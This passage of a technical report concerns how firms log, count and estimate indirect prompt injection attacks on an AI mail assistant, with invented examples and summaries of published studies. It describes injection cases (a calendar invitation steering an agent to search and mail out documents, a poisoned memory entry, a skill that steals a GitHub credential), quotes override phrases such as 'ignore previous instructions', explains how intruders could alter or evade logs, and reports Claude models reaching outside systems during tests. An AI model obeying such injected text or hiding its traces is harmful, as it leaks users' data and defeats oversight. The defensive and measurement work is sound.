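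Labels often disappear when the harness shortens or rewrites text. In a long session, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary (compaction). A summary of the employee's request and the invitation mixes trusted and untrusted material. If the harness marks the whole summary as untrusted, one bad email can block the rest of the session's work. If it drops the label, later checks cannot tell that the summary contains untrusted material. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

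Long-term memory has the same problem. Suppose a supplier claims in an email that invoices should go to a new bank account, and the assistant stores only "invoices go to the new account". The memory reads like the firm's own policy. Shah and Kathrotia summarise experiments by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, who found this loss of source information in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model they tested. When they stored a label of the source's authority with each memory, the resulting unauthorised actions stopped.

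### Following an input across several systems

To connect the invitation with the refused mail, a reviewer needs an identifier that appears in the logs of every system the agent touched. The harness creates one for the session and sends it with each tool call. The tool passes it to the calendar, document store or mail server, which writes it into its own log. A search for the identifier then returns the whole sequence. If an outside system doesn't store the identifier, the reviewer has to match entries by account, time and recipient, which only works if the systems' clocks agree and the agent has its own account.

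Without the identifier, none of the logs at the invented firm looks suspicious on its own. The calendar's log shows an ordinary invitation, and the document store's log shows a permitted search. The mail server's log shows nothing, because the action check blocked the email before it reached the server. Participants in NIST's workshops who complained about scattered logs were describing this problem.

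A memory entry must include the identifier of the mail it came from. An attack stored in memory may not take effect until a later session, which has a different session identifier, so session identifiers alone can't link the attack to that mail. The firm must also keep the record of the mail for as long as the memory entry exists, or the entry can't be traced to its source.

An agent's harness can run commands before the model reads anything. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill for Claude Code that Datadog's researchers reproduced in a controlled test. While the harness was preparing the skill's text, commands in the skill fetched the user's GitHub credential and sent it to the attacker. The model then read the skill and refused to run it. A log of only the model's inputs and outputs would have recorded the refusal but not the theft. The harness should therefore log every command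 it runs, including those that no model requested.

### Two proposals for logging more

Zhang and colleagues would extend logging well beyond prompt injection. They divide an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, and list fourteen kinds of threat, including model theft and runaway costs. For each threat, they describe how the attack works and which signals to record. Their approach borrows from endpoint detection and response, which means continuously monitoring a company's computers and investigating anything suspicious. They argue that tests before release cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, while guardrails check single messages or actions and can miss an attack that spans several stages.

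This position paper makes a stronger case for continuous logging than for its particular list of signals. It presents no measurements of which signals catch attacks or how many false alarms they cause. Most deployers also can't record several of the signals. For example, a firm that rents its model through an API can't record the model's internal states. Zhang and colleagues concede that rigorous audit logging isn't feasible with such limited access and ask cloud providers to expose more. A firm with a mail assistant can use the list to look for gaps in its own log without adopting all of it.

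Shah and Kathrotia propose something narrower and test it. Their harness writes a record each time information moves between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They count eight such transfers:

- reading a tool's result
- assembling the prompt
- compacting old messages
- writing to memory
- merging memories
- acting
- undoing earlier steps
- handing work to another agent

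Every record covers the same ground: when the transfer happened, who authorised it, what went in and out, and which checks ran.

One study compared how well different logs helped detect and diagnose faults in 240 multi-step sessions. Half of the sessions were harmless, and the other half contained planted faults of six kinds, such as an injection with a forged source or an approval that the agent reused after undoing a step.

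| What the log contained | Faulty sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged | Faulty sessions traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity traces (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight transfers, full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia found that input lineage mattered most for diagnosis. Input lineage is the chain of identifiers and labels that links each input to whatever the agent later made from it. Without it, they traced only 48.3% of the faulty sessions to the right step. Removing the data on approvals and saved states instead lowered the share to 65.0%.

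The test favours Shah and Kathrotia's design, however, because they chose the faults, the record and the checks, and several of the faults involve exactly the information that the other two logs lack. The results are good evidence that a log of tool calls misses whole classes of failure, but they don't show that a firm would detect 98% of real attacks. The test produced no false alarms in 120 harmless sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, which would mean about 145 false alarms in the invented firm's 5,820 logged sessions. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs broader tests with live models in production.

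The extra records add little delay and take up little storage, so overhead is a weak objection to keeping them. The typical delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 millionths of a second for seven of the eight transfers, and 81.6 millionths for the eighth, compaction. The average record took up 524 bytes. If the invented firm wrote one record for each of its 200,000 outside items, the week's records would take up about 105 megabytes. Storing the text of those items would take far more space, and agents that work from screenshots need even more, because the harness can't fetch an old screen again and must keep the image.

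### Tamper-evident logs, step by step

An intruder who hijacks an agent may also try to erase the traces, so the log has to be somewhere the agent can't write to directly. A hash chain helps reveal changes to the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and any change to the text changes the fingerprint.

1. The harness writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
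2. It puts that hash into the second entry, then calculates the hash of the second entry as a whole. In symbols, hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function.
3. It continues this way, so each hash depends on every entry before it.
4. At intervals, it sends the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators don't control.
5. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the chain and compares the result with the stored hash.

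If someone changes "untrusted" to "trusted" in entry 48,211, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 48,212. An intruder could recalculate every later hash to make the chain consistent again, but it would then end in a different hash from the one stored elsewhere in the fourth step. Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish such hashes on a public ledger. On artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries and added about 48 millionths of a second per event.

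The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. A compromised harness can log a false recipient and chain it correctly. The chain also doesn't protect the newest entries. If the firm stores a hash every hour, an intruder who controls the log can rewrite up to an hour of it. And if the same administrator controls both the log and the stored hash, the check offers an outsider no protection. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes an honest operator and an uncompromised harness. An outside auditor can't assume either, and should ask for the hash to go to a third party.

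Entries that were never written are the hardest to notice, because the chain of remaining entries can still be intact. Entries can be lost even without an attack. When Jing had several processes write to one log file simultaneously, 9.66% of the records were lost without an error with two processes, and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also broken, and a program that reads the file may skip them silently. The harness should number each entry before trying to write it, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers, and the weekly report should count both gaps and broken lines. An attacker can still steer the agent towards a route that the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia list both problems as unsolved.

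### OpenTelemetry and OWASP's verification standard

A firm can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines how programs record and export their activity. It organises traces into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or the use of a tool. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names fields for the agent, its version, the conversation and the data source. It also has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered. A difference between the two can reveal a change on the provider's side.

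These conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's site, directs readers to a new repository for everything about generative AI. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took place in June and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Wang, writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, advises firms to use the conventions but to pin and test the version they rely on. Otherwise an update could rename a field and make a weekly count wrongly drop to zero.

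The conventions also make few fields mandatory, which matters for security. For a call to an agent, the version that OpenTelemetry published before the move always requires only the names of the operation and the provider. Whether other fields are required depends on circumstances, and message content is not recorded unless the firm turns it on. Shah and Kathrotia note that the conventions have no field for an input's trust level or for the number of times an agent has used an approval. A firm can add these itself. It should also check whether its tracing software keeps only a sample of sessions. Sampling is normal for measuring speed, but if the invented firm had kept one session in ten, it would probably have lost the record of the invitation.

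OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) covers how to build and check a system, not how to format its logs. Jing cites its requirement that application code or a policy engine, not the model, must decide what an agent may access. The log can provide evidence of this if it records the rule and component behind each decision. In the invented entry, "blocked by the action check" identifies the component, but adding the rule number would make the decision easier to verify.

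### Full text and privacy

A reviewer can't judge an injection from its fingerprint. They have to read the invitation, and may also need to read the search results to find out what was at risk. But a full log of a mail assistant is a second copy of 400 people's correspondence, including messages from outsiders who never agreed to use the assistant. It would also be more convenient for a thief than the mailboxes. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal details in both the prompts and the answers of Datadog's own agents.

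The best compromise is to keep times, identifiers, labels, decisions and hashes in the chained log, and the text in an encrypted store with tighter access. Because the chain contains only the text's hash, the firm can delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash does little to protect guessable data such as email addresses, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and compare. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which an outsider can't reproduce without the secret key.

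The firm should redact passwords and access keys before the harness writes the text to the log, and leave a note of what kind of data was removed and where it was going. But a filter that strips every address from the invitation would also remove the address where the attacker wanted the documents sent. The firm should keep the originals of flagged items under restricted access. It can save space by storing each version of a system prompt once and referring to it by its hash. System prompts made up 69% of the input tokens in the customer traces that Datadog analysed.

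Access rules can match how people review the logs. Most of the weekly work needs only the chained log. Anyone who opens an employee's text should have to give a reason, and the store should log who opened it. Software that reads the text also needs protection, because a logged injection can attack it.

The invented firm has had a finding open for five weeks, so deleting text after 30 days would destroy evidence people still needed. It could delete text after 90 days, keep anything connected to an open finding until someone closes the finding, and keep the chained log for a year. These periods are only illustrative, and a firm that takes two months to notice a typical attack would need longer ones.

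### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for high-risk AI systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as Jing also notes. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and they must support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, so developers of other systems have to decide whether to log provenance labels, although it is hard to see how anyone could identify an injection without them.

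Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs they control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, who use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

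These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

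An assistant that summarises mail and finds documents would probably not count as high-risk. The CV-scoring model in David C's example probably would, and so could the invented firm's assistant if managers began using it to rank job applicants. The firm would then have to keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify whether the logs include the full text of each message, so the firm should take legal advice before it continues to delete that text at 90 days.

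## Counting injection attempts and blocks

Even with complete logs, the number of attacks reported depends on what someone decides to count. The invented firm confirmed 39 injection attempts in its week, but it could have correctly reported 34, 12 or 7 from the same log entries.

### What counts as one attempt

*Invented example. One week's confirmed attempts in four units*

| Unit | Counting rule | Total |
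|---|---|---|
| Items | Each hostile piece of content, every time a tool fetches it | 39 |
| Sessions | Each session that fetched at least one such item | 34 |
| Sources | Each sender or website | 12 |
| Campaigns | Each group of items that share a source or a template | 7 |

Twenty of the 39 items were copies of the fake supplier's newsletter, which came from three addresses. Five smaller groups had 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 items. The calendar invitation resembled none of them, so the firm counts it as a seventh campaign.

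The choice of unit also changes the rate. The firm found one attempt in about 5,100 items, but attempts affected 34 of its 5,820 logged sessions, or about one in 170. If another firm with the same record published only its session rate, a reader comparing that with this firm's item rate would think the other firm was attacked thirty times as often.

Detector errors have the same problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors, reports both the share of harmless tool outputs that a detector flags and the share of harmless tasks with at least one flag. The invented assistant reads about 34 outside items per logged session. If its detector wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless items, and the errors fall at random, false flags would interrupt about 13% of sessions.

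Totals can differ widely depending on whether a report counts injections, pages, hosts or templates. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for known injection phrases. They found 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 as injections. These came from only 363 templates and appeared on 11,722 pages at 2,042 hosts (sites or servers). One template, which asks for a story on some topic, accounted for 1,463 injections on two hosts. Another, which asks for the same fixed text over and over, accounted for 1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts. Counting injections makes the first template look like the bigger problem, even though the second appeared on about 500 times as many hosts.

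Khodayari and colleagues argue that the best unit to count depends on who wrote the text. If a site's operator wrote it, counting hosts is better, because the operator can add one instruction to thousands of pages. On a job board, many unrelated people post under one host, so it is better to count pages. The same reasoning applies to email. A firm can count a supplier's own domain as one source, but it should count full addresses for free email providers, because thousands of strangers share the same domain.

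The item works best as the basic unit of counting because the detector classifies each item separately. A hostile file that the agent opens in five sessions should count five times, because the agent had five chances to obey it. The report should give the number of campaigns next to the number of items.

### Grouping copies and variants

Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but attackers usually change a name or a number in each copy. Khodayari and colleagues therefore removed punctuation and capitalization and replaced numbers and random codes with placeholders. They then grouped texts whose sets of meaningful words overlapped by more than 0.75.

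Suppose one email contains the words "ignore, previous, instructions, forward, recent, contracts, address" and another has "invoices" in place of "contracts". They share six of eight distinct words. If the firm measures overlap as shared words divided by distinct words, the result is exactly 0.75, and the rule leaves the emails in separate groups. A short text can miss the threshold because of a single word, so the firm should also group attempts that send data to the same address or use the same web link.

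Even a generous threshold fails if the attacker rewrites the whole text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes this problem in automated red-teaming, where developers use software to attack their own agent and then train the agent on the attacks that worked. The paper compares two published attack tools on 560 pairs, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's task. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

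Reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the model a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's. The strongest of three new attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks after training on PISmith's collection, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, points out that these figures represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, which the team chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. That is a small difference to draw conclusions from, although PISmith's collection also did worse in two of the other three comparisons.

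He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few strategies. Both tools reward variety in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Two injections can share almost no words and still work the same way, for example by claiming that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Different names and account numbers make the texts look even less alike.

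PIPETTE therefore groups attacks by how they work:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. The method looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. It minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where X holds the descriptions, D the basic strategies, and Γ the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term penalises poor reproduction, and the second penalises using many strategies at once.
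4. A language model names the strategies, and the method merges those that are nearly the same.

To check their explanation, He and colleagues measured how well the strategies in each collection explained attacks from outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early point in training. PIPETTE's own attack tool, which is rewarded for new strategies, reached about 0.60. A language model assigns these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the success rates, but they are consistent with the view that many of the 7,132 injections were repeats.

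A firm with 39 attempts a week doesn't need this machinery, because a reviewer can write a short description of the strategy beside each campaign. The report should record strategy and campaign in separate fields, since unrelated attackers can use the same strategy and one attacker can try several. The number of strategies indicates how many kinds of weakness attackers are testing, and the number of campaigns is a rough count of separate efforts.

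Neither figure is a count of attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated mail assistant. They made 461,640 submissions with 208,095 different texts, or about 250 texts per person. One clustering method found 198 groups and left 92,615 texts ungrouped. One determined attacker can therefore look like many, so a report should not call seven campaigns "seven attackers".

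### Seven stages, from reading to harm

An injection attempt that a detector blocked and one that emptied a mailbox each count as one, so the report has to separate attempts by the stage they reached.

*Invented example. The same week by stage*

| Stage | What belongs here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | Outside items that the tools fetched | 200,000 |
| Flagged | Items that the input detector marked | 838, plus one action flagged by the action check |
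| Confirmed | Attempts that a reviewer judged to be real | 39 |
| Blocked | Confirmed attempts that a control stopped at some point | 38 before the model read them, 1 at the sending tool |
| Action attempted | Attempts after which the agent requested a tool call for the attacker | 1 |
| Action completed | Attempts after which such a call ran | 1, the document search |
| Harm done | Loss of data, money or work | None found; the invitation is still open |

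An attempt doesn't pass through these stages in a fixed order. The invitation appears under both "blocked" and "action completed" because the agent ran the search before the action check stopped the mail. The report shouldn't add the rows together or subtract blocks from attempts to get the number of successful attacks. That subtraction would give zero for this week, even though the agent ran the search.

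The number of successful attacks can change tenfold depending on which stage of an attack counts as success. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, an attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant called the sending tool with the right arguments. About 29,000 different texts triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also evaded the defences. The larger count is useful for judging how easily the model follows an attacker's instructions, and the smaller for judging how well the whole system resists attacks.

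Partial success is the hardest stage to count consistently. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored 14,560 test runs with two judging methods. They gave similar counts of full success (819 and 772 runs) but different counts of partial compliance (298 and 1,060). The share of runs in which the attack had some influence was therefore 7.6% by the first method and 12.6% by the second. A deployer can avoid much of this disagreement by counting tool calls, which the harness records, instead of judging whether the agent was "influenced".

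Under the first method, hostile text reached the model in a further 21.6% of runs, but the attack didn't succeed even partially and the agent didn't explicitly refuse it. In live use, such cases leave no block or action to count. If a reviewer finds one, it belongs under "confirmed" with a note that the model read the text and did nothing for the attacker.

A report needs a rule for whether an action counts as "completed" if somebody later reverses it. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents and checked the state of each website at the end of every run. It counted an attack as a success only if its effect was still present then, and separately recorded effects that had appeared and disappeared. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but an oversight report should count the action as completed and mention the reversal, because the action may have done harm before it was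 reversed. For example, a mail-forwarding rule that existed for five minutes may have copied confidential mail.

An attack can also do harm when the attacker doesn't get what they wanted. Under the attacks that Huang and colleagues generated, the agents' success rate on the users' own tasks fell from 61.9% to 44.4%, while the attackers achieved their goals in 20.36% of runs. At the invented firm, an unfinished summary would belong under harm as lost work, even if no data leaked.

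Percentages for later stages need their denominators. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, calculates overall success as the product of three rates:

overall success = injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

The retrieval rate covers only memories that the attacker managed to plant, and the usage rate covers only those that the agent later retrieved. If half of the hostile emails plant a memory, the agent retrieves 40% of those memories, and it acts on half of the ones it retrieves, then 10% of the attacks succeed. A report that gave only the 50% usage rate would make it seem that half of the attacks worked.

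### Google's scan of the public web

Stages describe how far an attempt got, but not what the attacker wanted. A study Google published in April 2026 provides useful categories for attackers' goals and also shows how difficult counting is.

Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web. A program first flagged pages containing familiar phrases, such as variants of "ignore instructions" or "if you are an AI". The Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

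The later steps were necessary because most matches in a naive search were harmless. Many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles that discuss prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues found similar results in part of the same archive, where they confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%).

Among the real injections, Google found harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page in the last group sent agents to a text that never finished loading. Google also found two malicious categories, which tried to steal data or destroy it. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes data theft attempts such as telling an assistant to collect IP addresses and credentials and mail them to the attacker. Other pages told the assistant to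 delete files on the user's machine. Google considered most of these crude experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't give the size of the two snapshots. Monthly snapshots range from 2 to 3 billion pages, so a larger snapshot could account for some of the rise. The 32% is a sign of growing interest in such attacks, but readers can't use it to estimate how common the attacks are.

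Google acknowledges that the archive leaves out most social media, along with sites that require a login or block crawlers, and that the search may miss uncommon phrases. The second gap also weakens the finding that attackers are unsophisticated, because a search for well-known phrases will mostly find people who use them. One successful email in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest contained none of the usual phrases. It posed as a note from a stressed colleague who asked for a confirmation message and offered pizza and beer in return. Scans of public pages also don't cover private mail, which is most of what the invented assistant reads.

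### A classification by intent

Google's categories need two additions before a firm can use them: payment fraud and unclear intent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes pages, found by the security company Forcepoint, that gave agents complete instructions for a PayPal payment or steered them to a donation link. Khodayari and colleagues couldn't determine the purpose of 2,632 injections, and without a class for unclear intent, reviewers would have to guess how to classify such cases.

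*Invented example. Confirmed attempts by intent*

| Class | What the text asks the agent to do | Attempts | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Find or send private information | 21 | 2 |
| Payment fraud | Pay someone or change payment details | 4 | 1 |
| Destruction | Delete or damage files, accounts or settings | 0 | 0 |
| Promotion | Favour a product, person or source | 8 | 1 |
| Deterrence | Stop reading, or waste time and computing power | 3 | 1 |
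| Prank or test | Do something odd but harmless | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | Abandon the task, for no evident purpose | 1 | 1 |

This table excludes articles about prompt injection because they aren't injection attempts. For the same reason, it excludes helpful guidance, such as a request that AI summaries remind readers to check a fact, unless that guidance overrides what the user asked for.

Reviewers should classify an injection by what it tells the agent to do, since they can rarely know the author's motives. A command to send away passwords counts as data theft even if a website owner wrote it as an experiment, because an agent that obeys will send them. If a text contains several instructions, reviewers should classify it by the most harmful one. Khodayari and colleagues allowed several labels for each injection, so their six main categories add up to 20,249 for 15,387 injections. That is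 fine for research, but a manager would probably mistake 20,249 for the number of injections.

Reports should record an attempt's class separately from the stage it reached. In the invented week, 21 attempts were aimed at theft, and 20 of them never reached the model. A prank that made the assistant act would reveal more about its weaknesses than those 20 did.

People may also classify the same attempts differently. Khodayari and colleagues put thousands of requests for random numbers and similar nonsense under "system disruption", a category they call offensive. Google might well have called some of them pranks or deterrence. A firm should write down its rules with examples, and shouldn't compare its percentages with published ones unless the rules match.

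### Why most flags are false

The input detector in the example catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless items. But fewer than one in twenty of the items it flags are real attacks, because attacks are so rare.

Suppose that 40 of the week's 200,000 items are injections. The firm can't observe this number directly, and estimating how many attacks no detector flagged is a separate task. The detector flags 95% of the 40 injections, which is 38, and 0.4% of the 199,960 harmless items, which is about 800. Precision is the share of flagged items that are injections, in this case 38 divided by 838, or about 4.5%.

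Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of items that are attacks (0.0002 in the example), r is recall (0.95) and f is the false positive rate (0.004). The table varies only π.

| Real injections in 200,000 items | True flags | False flags | Precision |
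|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 4 | 800 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 38 | 800 | 4.5% |
| 400 | 380 | 798 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 400 | 99.6% |

If attacks become ten times as common, precision rises from 4.5% to 32%, even though the detector is no better. A manager who saw only precision might mistake the increase in attacks for an improvement in security.

The last row shows why detectors can look so much better in published tests. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One detector they tested ranks a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. But at a threshold fixed on the training data, and with hijacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

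The false positive rate also varies. When Abbasi and colleagues changed the proportion of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks, the same detector's precision moved between 3.9% and 11.7%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. They chose those texts to provoke errors, so the figure doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. But if a security newsletter went to all 400 employees and the detector flagged a third of the copies, that week would have about 130 more false flags.

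Before a firm buys a detector, it should multiply the advertised false positive rate by its own traffic. Detectors are often tested at a rate of 1%, which would produce about 2,000 false flags a week here. With the same recall, the rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 harmless items, for half of the flags to be real. The firm can lower the rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then probably miss more attacks. False flags also take up reviewers' time, so the right threshold depends partly on how many people can review flags.

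### What a rise in blocks means

Suppose the invented firm's detector blocks 1,676 items the following week, twice as many as before. At least four events could cause that increase.

*Invented example. Four explanations for the same number of blocks*

| Explanation | Items read | Blocks per 1,000 items | Confirmed among the blocks | Share confirmed | Blocks when the firm rechecks last week's items |
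|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week, for comparison | 200,000 | 4.2 | 38 | 4.5% | 838 |
| Twice as much traffic | 400,000 | 4.2 | 76 | 4.5% | 838 |
| More attacks | 200,000 | 8.4 | 880 | 53% | 838 |
| More sensitive detector | 200,000 | 8.4 | 39 | 2.3% | About 1,676 |
| More harmless text that resembles attacks | 200,000 | 8.4 | 38 | 2.3% | 838 |

If blocks rose only because traffic grew, the rate stays at 4.2 blocks per 1,000 items read. If attacks have increased, the number of confirmed attempts per item rises. If blocks per item have doubled but confirmed attempts per item haven't changed, the extra blocks are false alarms. To find out why, the firm can run the current detector on last week's stored items. The detector has changed if it blocks twice as many of them as were blocked last week; otherwise, the incoming text has changed. Several causes may act at once, but these figures still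 help to separate them.

This check works only if the log records the detector's version and the firm keeps the text long enough. The firm should also note any change in what the detector is allowed to do, because if IT switches it from withholding items to only warning about them, blocks fall to zero while flags and attacks stay the same.

Blocks at the sending tool need a different denominator, because that control checks outgoing mail and most of what the agent reads never passes through it. The firm should divide these blocks by the number of times the agent tried to send outside mail.

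A real rise in confirmed attempts can still come from a single sender. If the 842 extra attempts in the third scenario were all copies of one mail, the number of campaigns among the blocks would rise only from 6 to 7. Old content can also inflate the count. Khodayari and colleagues found copies of some infected pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those pages already contained an injection then. An agent that visits such a page every week will add an attempt each time, so the report should separate items that are new to the firm from those it has seen before.

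Small changes usually get too much attention. A 32% rise, the same as in Google's malicious category, would take the firm from 38 confirmed attempts to 50. Even if attempts arrived independently at a constant rate, chance alone would make about one in six pairs of weeks differ by that much. The swings are larger in practice because copies of the same mail arrive together. The firm should print the counts next to any percentage and compare several weeks before calling a rise a trend.

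## Estimating the attacks that were missed

The firm confirmed 39 attempted attacks in the invented week, but others may have reached the assistant unnoticed. A firm can estimate how many it missed and how likely its agent was to obey them, using any of four methods. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Why block logs can't show recall

Recall is the share of real injections that a detector flags:

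recall = caught / (caught + missed)

The block log records only the number of attacks caught, which is 38 for the input detector. The log would look the same whether the detector missed 2 attacks (95% recall), 38 (50%) or 1,000 (under 4%). Precision is easier to measure because it depends only on flagged items, which reviewers already have.

User complaints can't be relied on to reveal missed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out that users usually see only an agent's final answer, and that an attack can carry out a harmful action without leaving any sign in that answer. The paper draws on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against every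 model.

The invented firm knows of one miss. The input detector gave the calendar invitation a score of 0.31 and let it through, so the detector's recall can't be higher than 38 out of 39, or 97%. The firm found the invitation only because the agent followed its instructions and the action check detected this. If the agent had ignored the invitation, the firm would probably still not know about it.

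### Reading a random sample

The most direct method is to read some of the items that the detector didn't flag. There were 199,162 of these in the week. Suppose an analyst reads 600 of them, chosen at random, and finds no injections.

This doesn't mean that there were none. If a share p of the unflagged items are injections, the chance that n random items contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave the sample empty one time in 20 is the solution of

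(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is very close to p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 items it gives an upper limit of 0.5%, with 95% confidence, and 0.5% of 199,162 is about 1,000. The sample therefore fits any number of misses up to about 1,000, and any recall from about 4% to 97%.

The result is vague because attacks are rare. If the detector missed two attacks, a sample of 600 would have a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them. To bring the upper limit down to 40 misses, the analyst would have to read about 15,000 items, which would take more than 80 hours at 20 seconds each.

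The analyst's time is better spent on items more likely to be attacks, such as those that scored between 0.3 and 0.8, those with text a person can't see, and those the agent read just before it did something unrelated to the user's request. Suppose that 3,000 unflagged items, not counting the invitation, fit at least one of these descriptions. The analyst reads 500 of them and 100 of the rest, and again finds no attacks. The upper limit for the risky group is now about 18 missed attacks. But the other 100 items are a sample of about 196,000, so the upper limit for that group is almost 5,900.

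Sampling by risk therefore finds more attacks per hour of reading, but it doesn't give a better limit for the whole week. The report should show the two groups separately. If the analyst finds attacks, the firm should divide the number found in each group by the share of that group the analyst read. For example, if the analyst read 500 of the 3,000 risky items and found one injection, that would suggest about six in that group.

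Some groups are small enough to read in full. The assistant could leak data mainly through mail to outside recipients, and staff approved only 231 such messages. An analyst could compare each one, and any mail the agent sent under a standing approval, with the request that led to it. This would show without statistical estimation whether any injection had led to a leak by mail, but it wouldn't count the injections that the agent read and ignored.

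The rule of three is valid only if the analyst recognises every injection in the sample. If the analyst overlooks half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 2,000. A firm can measure the share that the analyst overlooks by adding known injections to the sample without telling the analyst.

The method also assumes that the sample comes from everything the agent read. The 180 unlogged sessions break this assumption at the invented firm, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example. Claude models had gained access to outside companies' systems, without any prompt injection, during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts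 that the search had left out, so even reading all 141,000 would not have revealed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Testing whether a search finds known cases is a sensible check, but four is a very small sample. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so incidents of another kind might have been harder to find.

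### Planting test attacks

Seeded tests avoid the problem that real attacks are rare, because the firm decides how many attacks to plant. The input detector caught 95 of the 100 planted attacks. If it caught real attacks at the same rate, its 38 catches came from 38 / 0.95 = 40 real attacks, so it missed two. One of those is the invitation, which would leave one that nobody has found.

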